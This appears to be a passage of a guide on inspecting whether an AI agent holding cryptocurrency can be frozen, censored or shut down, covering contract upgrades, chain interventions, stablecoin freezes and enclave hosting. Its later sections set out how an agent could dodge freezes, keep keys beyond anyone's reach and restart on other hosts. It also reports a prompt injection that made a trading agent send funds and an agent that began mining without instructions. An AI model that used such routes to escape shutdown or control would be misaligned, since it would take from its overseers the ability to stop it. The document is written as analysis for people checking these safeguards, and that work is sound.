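Giving up the power to change a contract also means giving up the power to fix it. In 2017, many wallets from the company Parity relied on one shared logic contract that had no owner. A user called its setup function, became the owner and erased the code. *Security Vulnerabilities in Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2025) quotes a post about the flaw titled "anyone can kill your contract". The wallets still held their coins but no longer had the code to move them. Wang and colleagues put the loss at $155 million.

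The power to upgrade a contract creates its own risks. Wang and colleagues collected 37 incidents that arose from upgrades and involved more than $400 million. At SafeMoon, one misplaced exclamation mark reversed a check, so that everybody except the authorised accounts could create new tokens. In 14 incidents, someone inserted malicious code, usually after stealing a key. *Immutable Yet Mutable* (Qasse, 2024) found that 38% of the upgrades examined fixed vulnerabilities effectively, while 62% failed to fix them or added new ones.

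Fixed code makes most sense for a contract as short as Ana's, which an auditor can check line by line. It is riskier for a lending protocol with many interacting parts. Some developers accept that risk deliberately. For example, the developers of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins came from, made its core contracts unchangeable. Marino and Juels, by contrast, want researchers to explore building kill switches into contracts that AI agents deploy. Anyone who held such a switch would belong on the inspector's list.

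### When a fixed contract depends on one that isn't

Suppose Ana's contract pays Ben in USDC, a dollar stablecoin, rather than in the chain's own currency. Her contract's USDC balance is recorded in the USDC contract, an upgradeable proxy that had been upgraded three times by the end of 2024, according to Jin and colleagues. If a new version refused transfers from Ana's contract, Ben would get nothing, even though her code hadn't changed. An auditor who inspected only her contract would have concluded that the arrangement couldn't be changed.

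Tesseract Academy found that a single key could replace the USDC code on each of six chains, and that the key was different on each chain. It thinks Circle, the issuer, almost certainly guards these keys with strict internal procedures, but nobody can confirm that from the ledger.

Dependencies can also fail by accident. In 2023, an upgrade at Aave removed a function that other contracts relied on, and about $110 million was stuck for a week. An auditor can't count on a project's documentation to reveal such links. Jin and colleagues found 18 contracts belonging to the exchange Uniswap and 25 belonging to the staking service Lido that were missing from the official lists. The auditor therefore has to trace the calls and inspect each contract they reach; the median Ethereum contract transaction in 2024 involved four. DeFiScan, which rates protocols on how far they depend on particular people,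 also treats a protocol as inheriting the risks of whatever it relies on. A protocol can reduce these risks, for example by rejecting implausible prices from an oracle and switching to a fallback.

### What a pass establishes

If the contract and everything it relies on pass inspection, the inspected code will run when someone calls it, provided the chain processes the call. The inspection does not cover the caller. Suppose a DAO deploys a treasury contract that cannot be changed and pays out up to 1,000 coins a day on instructions signed with one address's key, which the DAO gives to an AI agent. An inspector can confirm that nobody can raise the limit. But if a thief copied the key, the members could not replace the address.

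## Check whether the chain's operators can block, freeze or reverse

Even if nobody can change a DAO's treasury contract, the people who run the blockchain may be able to stop a thief who has copied the agent's key. They could leave the thief's transactions out of new blocks, freeze the account that received the coins, or alter the ledger to undo the theft. They could use the same powers against an AI agent whose contracts have passed every inspection. How many of them must agree depends on the chain and the action. Validators' votes are usually weighted by their stake, the coins they have deposited.

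| Intervention | Who must take part | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a transaction | Validators, or the firms that assemble blocks for them | Any share causes some delay |
| Keep a transaction out for good | Validators who leave it out and also vote against blocks that contain it | More than half of the stake on Ethereum; about a third on chains where each block needs two-thirds |
| Freeze an account | Validators who install a list of blocked addresses | The same as for keeping a transaction out |
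| Move coins without the owner's signature | Node operators who install new software, or a committee that can replace the chain's core contracts | No fixed share for new software; otherwise whatever the committee's rules require |

### Leaving a transaction out

Suppose validators with 90% of Ethereum's stake refuse to include an agent's payment, while the rest treat it like any other. The protocol picks the proposer of each block at random, so each new block has a one in ten chance of including the payment. In general, if a share c of block producers censors independently, the payment enters the chain in the kth block with probability cᵏ⁻¹(1−c), and the average wait is 1/(1−c) blocks. With c at 90%, the average wait is ten blocks, or about two minutes, since Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds.

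The chance that the payment is still waiting is about 35% after ten blocks and below 1% after 44 blocks, or just under nine minutes. Even if 99% of producers refused it, the average wait would be 20 minutes. That delay hardly matters for an auditor's fee, but it could matter a great deal to an agent that must add money to a loan before a lending protocol sells its collateral.

Ethereum came fairly close to the 90% in this example after the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022. Most validators at the time left the choice of transactions to specialised builders, who assembled blocks and bid to have them used. Intermediaries called relays passed on the bids. A validator saw only a summary of the most profitable block until it had committed to propose it, so it could censor transactions without deciding to. *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024) reports that 79% of Ethereum's blocks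 complied with the sanctions when this system dominated. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that, at first, more than 80% of the blocks that came through relays were supplied by relays that openly censored.

At 80%, a sanctioned transaction waits five blocks on average, or one minute. The true delay was probably shorter, because the 80% includes blocks from censoring relays even when no builder had a sanctioned transaction to leave out. All the relays that promised to comply also let some sanctioned transactions through. These figures are a poor guide to Ethereum in late 2026, because the Treasury lifted the Tornado Cash sanctions in March 2025, which removed the main reason for relays to censor.

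The formula assumes that validators decide independently whether to censor. *SoK* (2022), a survey of how middlemen profit from ordering transactions, found that a single relay carried nearly 80% of Ethereum's blocks, so one company's policy could determine c for most of the network. The formula also assumes that censoring validators accept blocks from validators who don't censor. If validators with more than half of the stake voted against every block that contained the agent's payment, those blocks would not stay in the chain and the payment would never go through. Allen and colleagues describe censorship resistance as staying available even when adversaries control "a subset of validators", but a majority is too large a subset. Other users could respond by adopting software that removes the censoring validators' deposits, but that would be a crisis for the whole chain.

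Producers also leave out transactions for commercial reasons. On BNB Chain, a network associated with the exchange Binance, only approved builders may bid to fill a block. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) found that these builders routinely drop valid transactions that would reduce their profit, and that validators enforce a minimum fee. An agent can often get its transaction included by paying more, unless it is under sanctions.

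### Inclusion lists

Ethereum developers have proposed inclusion lists to limit builders' choice of which transactions to include. In one design, FOCIL, the protocol picks 16 validators at random for each block, and each validator publishes a list of pending transactions it has seen. The builder must include the listed transactions if they are valid and the block has room. Other validators vote against a block that breaks this rule.

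If 90% of validators censor, the chance that all 16 leave the agent's payment off their lists is 0.9¹⁶, or about 18.5%. The average wait then falls from ten blocks to about 1.2. The lists work only if most validators enforce them when they vote, so they help against a few dominant builders but not against a majority boycott. They also don't help against a freeze written into the chain's rules, because a transaction that breaks the rules isn't valid.

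An inspector should count inclusion lists as a protection only on a chain whose validators already enforce them, and should check what the chain's developers mean by the term. On BNB Chain, for example, "inclusion lists" are private, and validators use them to insert their own low-fee transactions without competing for space.

### The DAO and the Ethereum fork

In 2016, Ethereum's users altered the ledger to take coins back from a thief. The victim was an investment fund called The DAO, which had no directors or employees. Its token holders were to vote on which ventures to back. The fund opened to investors on 30 April, and by 21 May more than 11,000 people had put in over $150 million. It eventually held 11.5 million ether, Ethereum's currency, or roughly 14% of all the ether in existence.

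The DAO's code paid money out before it lowered the recipient's balance. On Ethereum, a payment to a contract can trigger that contract's code. If The DAO owed an attacker's contract 100 ether, the attacker's code could request the payment again as soon as it arrived. The balance would still show 100, so The DAO would pay another 100, and the cycle could repeat many times before the first request finished.

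Peter Vessenes, a developer, wrote publicly about this type of flaw on 9 June, and by 14 June other developers had proposed fixes, which needed the members' approval. The members had not yet given it on 17 June, when the attacker took 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million.

The DAO's rules held the stolen ether in an account from which nobody could withdraw for at least 28 days. During that time, volunteer programmers worked to secure the ether that other attackers might still take. Some of Ethereum's users wanted to take back the stolen ether, while others thought the attack was unethical but valid because the attacker had done only what the code allowed.

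Those who wanted the money back prevailed through a hard fork, a software change that is incompatible with the old version. The new version made a one-time exception to the normal rules. At a set block, it moved The DAO's ether, including the stolen coins, without the attacker's signature to a recovery contract where investors could exchange their tokens for ether. The fork took effect on 20 July 2016 and recovered almost all of the money.

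No vote could force every node operator to install the new version. Operators who kept the old one rejected the transfer, because under their rules nobody had authorised it, and continued with the unaltered ledger. That chain became Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. Anyone who had held ether before the fork now had coins on both chains. The forked chain kept the name Ethereum, and most users and exchanges treated it as the real one. The rescue depended on their choice, because investors would have gained little from recovering coins on a chain that nobody used.

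A fork could also empty an AI agent's account, regardless of its contracts or who holds its key. But the agent would have to matter to many people. The ether stolen from The DAO was more than 4% of the total supply, so much of the community had a stake in the outcome. A year later, Ethereum's users did not fork again to free the coins stuck in Parity's wallets, although these were worth about three times as much in dollars as the stolen ether.

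### Freezes on Sui and Arbitrum

Recent interventions have needed far fewer people. After the May 2025 theft from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, a freeze on Sui trapped $162 million of the stolen assets. According to Elem and Talmon, Sui used a list of blocked addresses that operators can change in the software's settings, without a fork. DailyCoin's *16 Major Blockchains Can Freeze User Funds* attributes the freeze to the Sui Foundation, which supports the chain's development. Such a list has no effect until validators with enough stake apply it, so an inspector should ask how readily they follow the foundation's advice. Even then, the list only holds the coins in place, and returning them to their owners takes a further step.

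Arbitrum's Security Council can take that step too. Arbitrum is a "layer 2", a chain that processes transactions on its own computers and records the results on Ethereum, where contracts govern it. The council has 12 members, elected by holders of Arbitrum's ARB token, and any nine of them can replace those contracts immediately. The Arbitrum DAO's constitution allows the council to use this emergency power when users' funds are in imminent danger (CCPress, 2026).

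On 18 April 2026, attackers stole tokens worth about $292 million from KelpDAO, a project that issues tokens backed by ether, according to BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH*. Some of the proceeds ended up as ether on Arbitrum. Arbitrum's Security Council froze 30,766 ether there on 20 April, New York time, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. Law enforcement had given the council information about the attackers' identity. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) valued the frozen ether at $71.1 million, about a quarter of the amount stolen.

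Although everyone called this a freeze, the council moved the coins. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) sets out how:

1. The council replaced Arbitrum's inbox contract on Ethereum, which receives messages for the layer 2, with a version that could name any address as the sender of a message.
2. It sent a message in the name of the attackers' address, ordering a transfer of the ether to an address from which only a further governance action can release it.
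3. It restored the original contract.

All three steps took effect together or not at all, so nobody else could use the altered contract in between. The council took the coins through the inbox, a contract that also helps protect users from censorship. A single operator, the sequencer, puts Arbitrum's ordinary transactions in order. If it leaves out a user's transaction, the user can send it through the inbox instead.

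This did not use the attackers' private key, so an agent that keeps its key in an enclave, where no person has ever seen it, would be equally exposed on Arbitrum.

The council acted much faster the second time. Thieves began emptying Binance's wallets at 20:05 UTC on 29 October 2026 (Novaknown, *Binance's $6.36bn Hack*, 2026). About four hours later, at 00:08 UTC, the council used the same method to freeze 8,426 ether and about 74.6 million ARB tokens (蕃新聞, *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB*, 2026). Brooks valued the frozen assets at $30 million (*Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, 2026).

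Releasing coins takes much longer. For the April ether, Goverland lists a week of discussion, a week for an informal poll, three days' notice, 14 days of voting and at least 18 days of compulsory waiting, about 49 days in all. Courts can add to the delay. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, served the DAO with a restraining notice on behalf of people with unpaid judgments against North Korea, and the members needed a court's permission to vote safely. Binance asked for the October coins on 5 November. By 2 December, members had cast 160.6 million tokens in favour, above the minimum of 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

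The council says that only the DAO's governance process can release frozen coins. But nine council members could presumably move them again the same way as before, so this seems to be a commitment by the council rather than a technical limit on it.

### How many chains can do this

The exchange Bybit (2025) examined 166 blockchains using AI-driven analysis and manual review. It found that 16, including BNB Chain, Sui and Aptos, had code for freezing users' funds, and that another 19 could add it with small changes. The two groups make up about 21% of the sample.

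Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues* describes three ways in which these chains block an address. The blacklist can be public and written into the chain's software, private and kept in a settings file, as on Sui, or enforced through a smart contract. A public blacklist is the easiest for an outsider to check. VeChain first used a built-in blacklist in 2019 after a $6.6 million theft, and BNB Chain used one in 2022 to limit the losses from a $570 million exploit to between $100 million and $110 million, according to DailyCoin's account of the survey.

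The survey is useful for identifying chains open to intervention, but it does not prove that the other 131 are safe. ForkLog lists Arbitrum among the 19 that could add a freezing function quickly, and Arbitrum's council did so five months after the survey appeared. Ethereum is on neither list, yet its users reversed the theft from The DAO without a freezing function. An inspector should therefore look for a blacklist in the code, a committee that can upgrade the chain, and earlier interventions.

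### Governable chains or rare rescues

Some people conclude from these cases that blockchains can be governed. If a chain's operators can identify a thief, freeze the stolen coins and return them, they could take the same steps against a harmful agent. Others reply that only a few chains have done this, in a few emergencies, and that an agent on a chain like Bitcoin faces little risk of it.

The Binance theft supports the second view for the largest chains. The thieves held coins on both Arbitrum and the bigger networks, and Arbitrum's council took $30 million from them within hours. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) estimates that the thieves still held about $2.4 billion. Novaknown describes this as more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze. The ether alone was worth far more in dollars than the coins stolen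 from The DAO, but it was only about a third of one percent of ether's supply. Most of the frozen money was in stablecoins, which issuers can freeze without the validators' help.

Arbitrum has had at least five emergency actions in little more than a year, including the two freezes. *Security Council Emergency Action* (Arbitrum Foundation, 2025) describes a software repair that the council completed about two hours after the foundation alerted it. In May 2026, the council repaired a flaw in a governance contract, which took almost three days. *아비트럼, AI 공격 우려에 스타일러스 신규 활성화 차단…기존 계약은 그대로 작동* (채, 2026) reports that on 2 October 2026 the council stopped developers from activating new contracts of a type called Stylus because of fears of AI-driven attacks, while existing ones kept running. The Stylus decision did not affect anyone's coins, but it would have prevented an agent from launching new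 programs of that type.

Robby Greenfield, commenting below the Arbitrum Foundation's notice, considered the April freeze the right decision but warned that nothing stops the ability to impersonate an address from being used for purposes other than recovering stolen funds. Another commenter pointed out that the council had published no criteria for using this ability. The known cases all involved obvious thefts whose victims wanted their money back, so they are weaker evidence that operators would act against an agent that had broken no law or whose harm was in dispute.

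An agent that expects a freeze can also move its money to another chain. 蕃新聞 links to a report that the Binance thieves used the exchange network THORChain to convert about 80% of their stolen SOL (Solana's currency) into bitcoin to avoid being frozen. An agent that can trade on several chains could do the same, so the council's four hours may be too long to stop one that starts moving its money as soon as something goes wrong.

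## Check whether the agent's money can be frozen or seized

The Binance thieves held the private keys to everything they took. Within hours, issuers had still blocked more than $2.3 billion of it in stablecoins, though the thieves could still use their bitcoin. Some of an AI agent's holdings are likewise easier to freeze or seize than others, so an inspector should sort them by who else can do so.

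| Holding | Who can freeze it | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| A chain's own coin, such as bitcoin or ether | No issuer; on some chains, the operators | Anyone who obtains the key; on some chains, the operators |
| A stablecoin | The company that issues it | Anyone who obtains the key; the issuer, if its contract allows this |
| A balance at an exchange | The exchange | The exchange, including on a court's order |

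Some issuers can also freeze tokens that aren't stablecoins. Daodu (2026) reports in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that the crypto company World Liberty Financial froze 48 million of its own WLFI tokens after the theft, as well as $27 million of its stablecoin. An inspector also shouldn't rely on a token's name, because "Bitcoin" on Ethereum is usually a token that represents coins in a company's custody, and that company can refuse to hand them over.

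### How an issuer freezes a stablecoin

Suppose an agent tries to send 500 USDC to a hosting company. The USDC contract records each address's balance and checks a blacklist before changing it. If Circle, the issuer, has blacklisted the agent's address, the transfer fails even though the signature is valid. Circle doesn't need the agent's key to do this. The block covers only USDC at that address, so the agent could still spend its ether from there, or USDC it keeps at an address Circle hasn't blacklisted.

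Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, can also destroy the tokens at a blacklisted address and issue the same number to somebody else, in effect seizing them without the key. According to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), Tether has returned about $1.2 billion this way, while Circle's USDC contract has no equivalent function. Circle could presumably add one, since the contract is upgradeable.

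Issuers can act quickly once they know which addresses to block. Novaknown reports that Tether froze 971.1 million USDT 37 minutes after the main sweep of Binance's wallets, and that Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. Tether's figure had reached nearly $1.57 billion by the end of the day, according to Reuters' *Tether, Circle freeze $2.38 billion after Binance reports security incident* (2026). But the thieves took most of the money in only about 20 minutes, and an agent that swapped its stablecoins for bitcoin within the next 15 minutes would have escaped both freezes. The thieves later swapped some of their other assets for bitcoin. By 7 November, the analytics firm Elliptic had traced about $175 million of the stolen funds into roughly 2,300 bitcoin, according to EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026).

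Elliptic estimated that issuers and Arbitrum's council froze or seized about 44% of the Binance loot, compared with about 3% recovered after the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit. The Bybit thieves took mostly ether and tokens tied to it, so much of the difference is probably due to what the thieves stole, not only to faster responses.

Daodu warns that an issuer can also freeze the money of an innocent person whose address received stolen tokens in an ordinary trade. An agent that trades with strangers all day runs the same risk, and it may have no one to contest the freeze on its behalf.

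### How much issuers have frozen

Tether has frozen more than $7 billion in 73 countries, according to *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다* (채, 2026), published on 13 November. When Tether froze $344 million at two addresses, *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination with U.S. Law Enforcement* (yyctrader) reported a company total of just over $4.4 billion, about half of it frozen in cooperation with US authorities. The Binance freeze accounts for more than half of the increase since then. The $823 million figure for Circle in *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) covers only the Binance theft, so it isn't comparable with Tether's running total.

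Whoever launches an agent should treat a freeze of its USDT as likely to be permanent. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, counts 4,858 addresses that Tether blacklisted over twelve months, with $2.24 billion in them. Only 3.6% of all the addresses Tether has ever blacklisted have come off the list, and in 2025 the company destroyed more than half of the USDT it had frozen. Many owners may never have challenged a freeze, so the low release rate doesn't mean that Tether is nearly always right.

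On 12 November, Tether also announced a task force with the Tron blockchain and the analytics firm Chainalysis to find and freeze criminal USDT on Tron without waiting for a complaint. The task force has no verified results yet.

The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, will allow a company to issue a dollar stablecoin for payments only if it has the technical ability to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy tokens, or to block their transfer, and does obey them. An order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision, and the people affected must be able to appeal. Issuers will also come under the same anti-money-laundering law as banks. Exchanges may not offer a foreign company's stablecoin to Americans unless that company can and will obey such orders too. Under the Act, these rules take effect no later than 18 January 2027.

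A developer who wants a dollar stablecoin that no company can freeze would therefore have to avoid the regulated issuers. Some contracts issue stablecoins backed by other cryptocurrency and have no blacklist. If part of that collateral is USDC, however, Circle could freeze it, and the stablecoin might lose its value even though the agent's own tokens were never frozen.

### Balances at an exchange

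When an agent keeps money at an exchange, the exchange holds the keys and the agent has only an entry in the exchange's database. The exchange can freeze the agent's balance by changing that entry. It can also lock out all its customers at once, as Binance did when it suspended all deposits and withdrawals after a theft, according to Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). An agent whose server bill fell due that day could not have paid it from a Binance account.

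The law also requires regulated exchanges to identify their customers. Allen and colleagues cite 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, which treats exchangers and administrators of virtual currency, but not ordinary users, as money transmitters. So an agent can create its own address without registering with anybody, but a regulated exchange has to know whose account it is opening. Allen and colleagues see some promise for agents in payments that don't require a human owner, as traditional payments do, but using a regulated exchange brings that requirement back.

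### Seizure by key

Governments have seized a great deal of bitcoin, even though it has no issuer. In February 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it had seized more than 94,000 bitcoin, then worth about $3.6 billion, that had been stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. Investigators used a warrant to search an online account belonging to Ilya Lichtenstein, who later admitted to the theft. They decrypted a file in the account and found private keys to the wallet that had received the coins. The keys let them send the bitcoin to the government in an ordinary transaction, without breaking Bitcoin's cryptography or persuading its miners to cooperate.

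That method depends on somebody having a copy of the key. If the only copy is in an enclave, a search of the developer's files will not find it, and seizing the computer may not reveal it either. Investigators would then have to try something else:

- They could order the developer to install an update that sends the coins to them, if the developer kept the power to update the agent.
- They could look for a backup. Without one, a broken chip would destroy the agent's fortune, so a careful developer has good reason to make one.
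- They could attack the chip itself.
- They could trick the agent into paying them. An attacker did this to AIxbt, a popular trading agent, by injecting a command that made it send away $100,000 worth of ether.

If all of these fail, they can switch the computer off, and then nobody, including the agent, can spend the money. That would be enough for a government that only wanted to stop the agent, but people whose money the agent had stolen wouldn't get it back. An enclave therefore protects bitcoin better against seizure than against a freeze. It doesn't protect a stablecoin against its issuer, because the issuer doesn't need the key.

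### Whether cryptocurrency gives agents new ways to do harm

Marino and Juels, who describe the AIxbt case, argue that access to cryptocurrency makes an AI agent dangerous in ways that a bank account does not. Banks hold most ordinary money. They must identify their customers, they can stop a suspicious payment, and they can often reverse a mistaken one. An agent that pays in cryptocurrency may meet none of these controls. Marino and Juels derive three dangers from this:

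- *Autonomy*: nobody may be able to stop the agent's payments or undo them, whether the cause is an error, a criminal owner or a goal that its developers never intended.
- *Anonymity*: investigators may be unable to connect an address to the agent behind it, or even to tell that an agent rather than a person is using it.
- *Automaticity*: a smart contract that guarantees payment lets an agent recruit helpers who would otherwise have no reason to trust it. If the contract offers a reward for a crime, the offer may stand after someone has shut down the agent.

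They think the ability to use cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, because money helps with almost any goal. An agent could trade innocently at first, then spend the profits on computers to copy itself or attack others.

Their real cases are more modest. Besides AIxbt, they describe an agent named Lobstar Wilde that sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip, and an agent at Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency without instructions. The mistaken tip and the command injected into AIxbt illustrate how hard it is to get a payment back, but neither case involved anyone trying and failing to stop an agent.

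Marino and Juels write that blockchain accounts "generally cannot be frozen", but they concede that exchanges, stablecoin issuers and companies that keep customers' keys remain points of control. They accept that these controls reduce the dangers, and some of their proposed defences rely on them. For example, a stablecoin issuer could demand evidence that a human approved an unusual payment, perhaps through a biometric check in a mobile app. However, they argue that an agent could learn to avoid such controls by choosing exchanges and stablecoins with lax checks, or by sending its money through a mixer, a service that obscures where coins came from.

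The concession deserves more prominence than their paper gives it, because much of the payment infrastructure for agents uses stablecoins. Marino and Juels list x402, a standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins, and Masumi, a network that provides agents with stablecoin wallets. An agent that relies on these systems holds its money in the form that is easiest to freeze. It could reduce the risk by keeping its savings in bitcoin and buying stablecoins only when a bill is due, so that an issuer could freeze one payment but not the savings.

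Their argument about anonymity is stronger. Issuers froze the Binance money quickly because the huge theft had drawn attention and analysts were already tracking the coins. An agent that earns money through ordinary trades gives nobody a reason to look at its address, so an issuer wouldn't know to freeze it.

A critic could still reply that criminals have used cryptocurrency in all these ways for years, and that only the user is new. Marino and Juels answer that agents can work at a much larger scale, make errors of their own and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. These differences are a reason to expect more of the same harms, and perhaps some that no person intended, but agents can't spend frozen stablecoins any more easily than thieves can.

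### If the signatures fail

All of these checks assume that nobody can forge a signature. On Bitcoin and Ethereum, this depends on the mathematics of elliptic curves. Computing a public key from a private key is easy, but the reverse should be infeasible. Once an Ethereum account has sent a transaction, anyone can recover its public key from the signature. If someone found a practical way to compute the private key from the public key, they could empty the account of any agent that had sent a transaction, even if the private key were kept in an enclave.

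In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

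The statement therefore does not settle whether any particular blockchain is affected. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), published a day later, points out that it leaves open whether the flaws affect the elliptic-curve mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures. Official warnings on 2 December had not settled the matter either. Three US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, separately called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the joint statement as a strong sign that no general collapse is imminent.

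Bitcoin traded at about $75,600 on 5 November, according to Basis Desk, and at about $43,300 around the time of the joint statement, according to The Rupture Brief. Whatever caused the fall, an agent that held all its savings in bitcoin to avoid a freeze would have lost more than 40% of its money in dollar terms, even if nobody else had used its key.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027. No single company can make that switch for a blockchain. Its node operators have to adopt software that accepts a new kind of signature, and then the owners usually have to move their coins to new accounts. An agent could move its own savings if its software allowed it. But if a DAO's treasury contract can't be changed and is controlled by one address, it would keep accepting the old kind of signature from that address unless the chain's developers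 found a way to replace it.

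## Check where the model runs and who can cut it off

An agent stops making decisions as soon as somebody switches off its model, even if it holds its own key, keeps its funds in bitcoin and uses contracts that nobody can change. Its coins stay on the chain, but it sends no new instructions. This part of the inspection therefore covers the ordinary computers that run the model and the people who operate them.

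### What an agent needs to keep deciding

Suppose a DAO gives an agent 200,000 coins to trade with. To keep trading, the agent needs:

- *Model weights*: the numbers that training produced, or access to a company that has them.
- *Computers*: machines to run the model and the software around it.
- *Data*: prices, account balances and messages.
- *Accounts*: with a hosting company, a data seller or a social network, for example.
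- *Income*: enough to pay for the rest, in a form that the sellers accept and no issuer has frozen.

Losing one of these doesn't always stop an agent cleanly. If the price feed fails, the agent may keep trading on outdated prices unless its software is written to stop. An inspector should test such failures before the agent has real money.

The people who build these agents mostly accept that they are easy to cut off. A game developer interviewed by Hu and colleagues expected most of today's agents to "collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access" (an API lets one program use another company's service). Two other interviewees also thought that removing such support would deactivate an agent. The developer made an exception for an agent whose logic is entirely in smart contracts, but a large language model can't run in a smart contract, so the exception covers only much simpler programs.

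Thirteen interviews and ten recorded talks cannot show how many agents would fail. Hu and colleagues found their interviewees by writing to known developers and following up referrals, and eight of the ten talks came from one Ethereum summit. The researchers also didn't cut anything off to see what would happen. But most of the interviewees and speakers work on decentralised technology and have reason to exaggerate how robust it is, so their doubts deserve some weight. Those doubts are hard to reconcile with the study's claim that an agent can "continue running forever" as long as it pays a compute network in cryptocurrency.

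One interviewee raised the opposite difficulty, that it is very hard to prove an agent has stopped for good and will not start again somewhere else. Cutting off the known copy is enough only if no other copies exist.

### Three ways to run the model

| Set-up | Who can end it | What might keep the agent going |
|---|---|---|
| A company's model service | The company; whoever runs the agent's own software | Switching to another company's model |
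| An open-weight model on a rented server | The hosting company; whoever controls the hosting account | Copies of the weights, the key and the agent's memory elsewhere |
| An open-weight model in enclaves on a decentralised compute network | Each host, for its own machine; whoever controls the service that hands out the agent's key | Other hosts with suitable machines, and money to pay them |

When a company offers a model as a service, the weights never leave the company. On 12 June 2026, software users lost access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. A script run by Willison (2026) recorded the loss at 6:59 pm Pacific time. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible way to bypass the model's safeguards. An agent that relied on this model alone would have stopped making decisions that evening, even if it had done nothing wrong and its money was on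 a chain that no one could censor. Its software could have switched to another model only if someone had prepared for that.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. Nobody can recall copies already downloaded, so the developer can no longer stop an agent that uses one. The hosting company can stop the agent, and can also read its private key from the server's memory unless the key is in an enclave.

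A decentralised compute network is a market in which independent operators rent out computers for cryptocurrency. In their survey, Allen and colleagues report that in late 2025 the Theta network advertised savings of 50–70%, and the Akash network reported savings of 70–85% compared with Amazon's cloud. These are the networks' own figures, and Allen and colleagues call for more rigorous comparisons. Running a finished model suits these networks better than training one, because it needs far fewer chips and less traffic between them.

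Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, point out that an agent can already buy its own model access this way. Venice sells access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, and the Phala network rents out enclaves. The lack of accounts makes it harder for a seller to single out one agent, though the seller could still close the service to everybody.

If one host on such a network unplugs its machine, the agent can move to another. Ending the agent for good would mean persuading every suitable host to refuse it, or disabling something that all its copies share. The number of suitable hosts depends on the model. Allen and colleagues say 16 Nvidia H100 chips are enough to serve DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Few people have those at home, so an agent that needs a very capable model may be limited to a small number of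 professional operators. A smaller model can run in more places but may make worse decisions.

### How an enclave creates a key and proves it

An enclave is meant to let an agent use somebody else's computer without trusting its owner. For a cryptocurrency wallet, it works like this:

1. The processor loads the agent's software into protected memory and computes a fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
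2. The software generates a private key from random numbers and derives the matching public address. It never sends the key outside the enclave.
3. The processor issues an attestation that contains the fingerprint, the address and details of the hardware's security version. A series of certificates links the signature to the chip maker's own key.
4. Anyone who wants to check the claim verifies the signature, builds the software from its published source code and compares the fingerprints.
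5. The same person reads the source code, because a matching fingerprint doesn't rule out an instruction to send the key to the developer.

Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes TEE_HEE, an agent that used this method to control both an Ethereum wallet and an account on X. The X account was harder because people had known its password. The builders gave the enclave an email account with no recovery options, and the enclave's software changed the password to one that only it held. It then changed the X account's password in the same way and removed any phone number, connected app or open session through which a person might get back in. Immediately afterwards, it produced an attestation that included the X account's name.

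This was good evidence that nobody else could post from the account, but the attestation covered the software that sent prompts to the model, not the model itself. TEE_HEE used OpenRouter, an outside service that the builders trusted to run the model faithfully. The software was also due to release the passwords to its administrators after seven days. The agent ran on one machine, and the builders said they could "simply pull the power plug".

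### Restarting on another host

A key held only in an enclave's working memory disappears when the power goes off. The enclave can save an encrypted copy that only the same chip can open. This copy helps after a power cut, but not if the host keeps the machine.

To survive the loss of its machine, the agent needs a key service, which usually runs in enclaves on several other computers. The service stores the agent's key and a list of approved software fingerprints. When a new host loads the agent's software, its enclave sends the service an attestation. The service checks the attestation's signature and fingerprint, then sends the key through an encrypted channel that only that enclave can read. The agent loads the latest backup of its memory and resumes trading from the same address.

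The developer who told Hu and colleagues that he couldn't get into his agent's email described a key service of this kind. A single key, a group of keyholders or a DAO's rules can govern the agent's updates and operation. Whoever controls the list of approved fingerprints could approve a version of the software that sends the agent's money away, or approve nothing and wait for the current machine to fail. An inspector should therefore trace this power just as they would trace the power to upgrade a contract.

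### What still depends on the chip maker and the host

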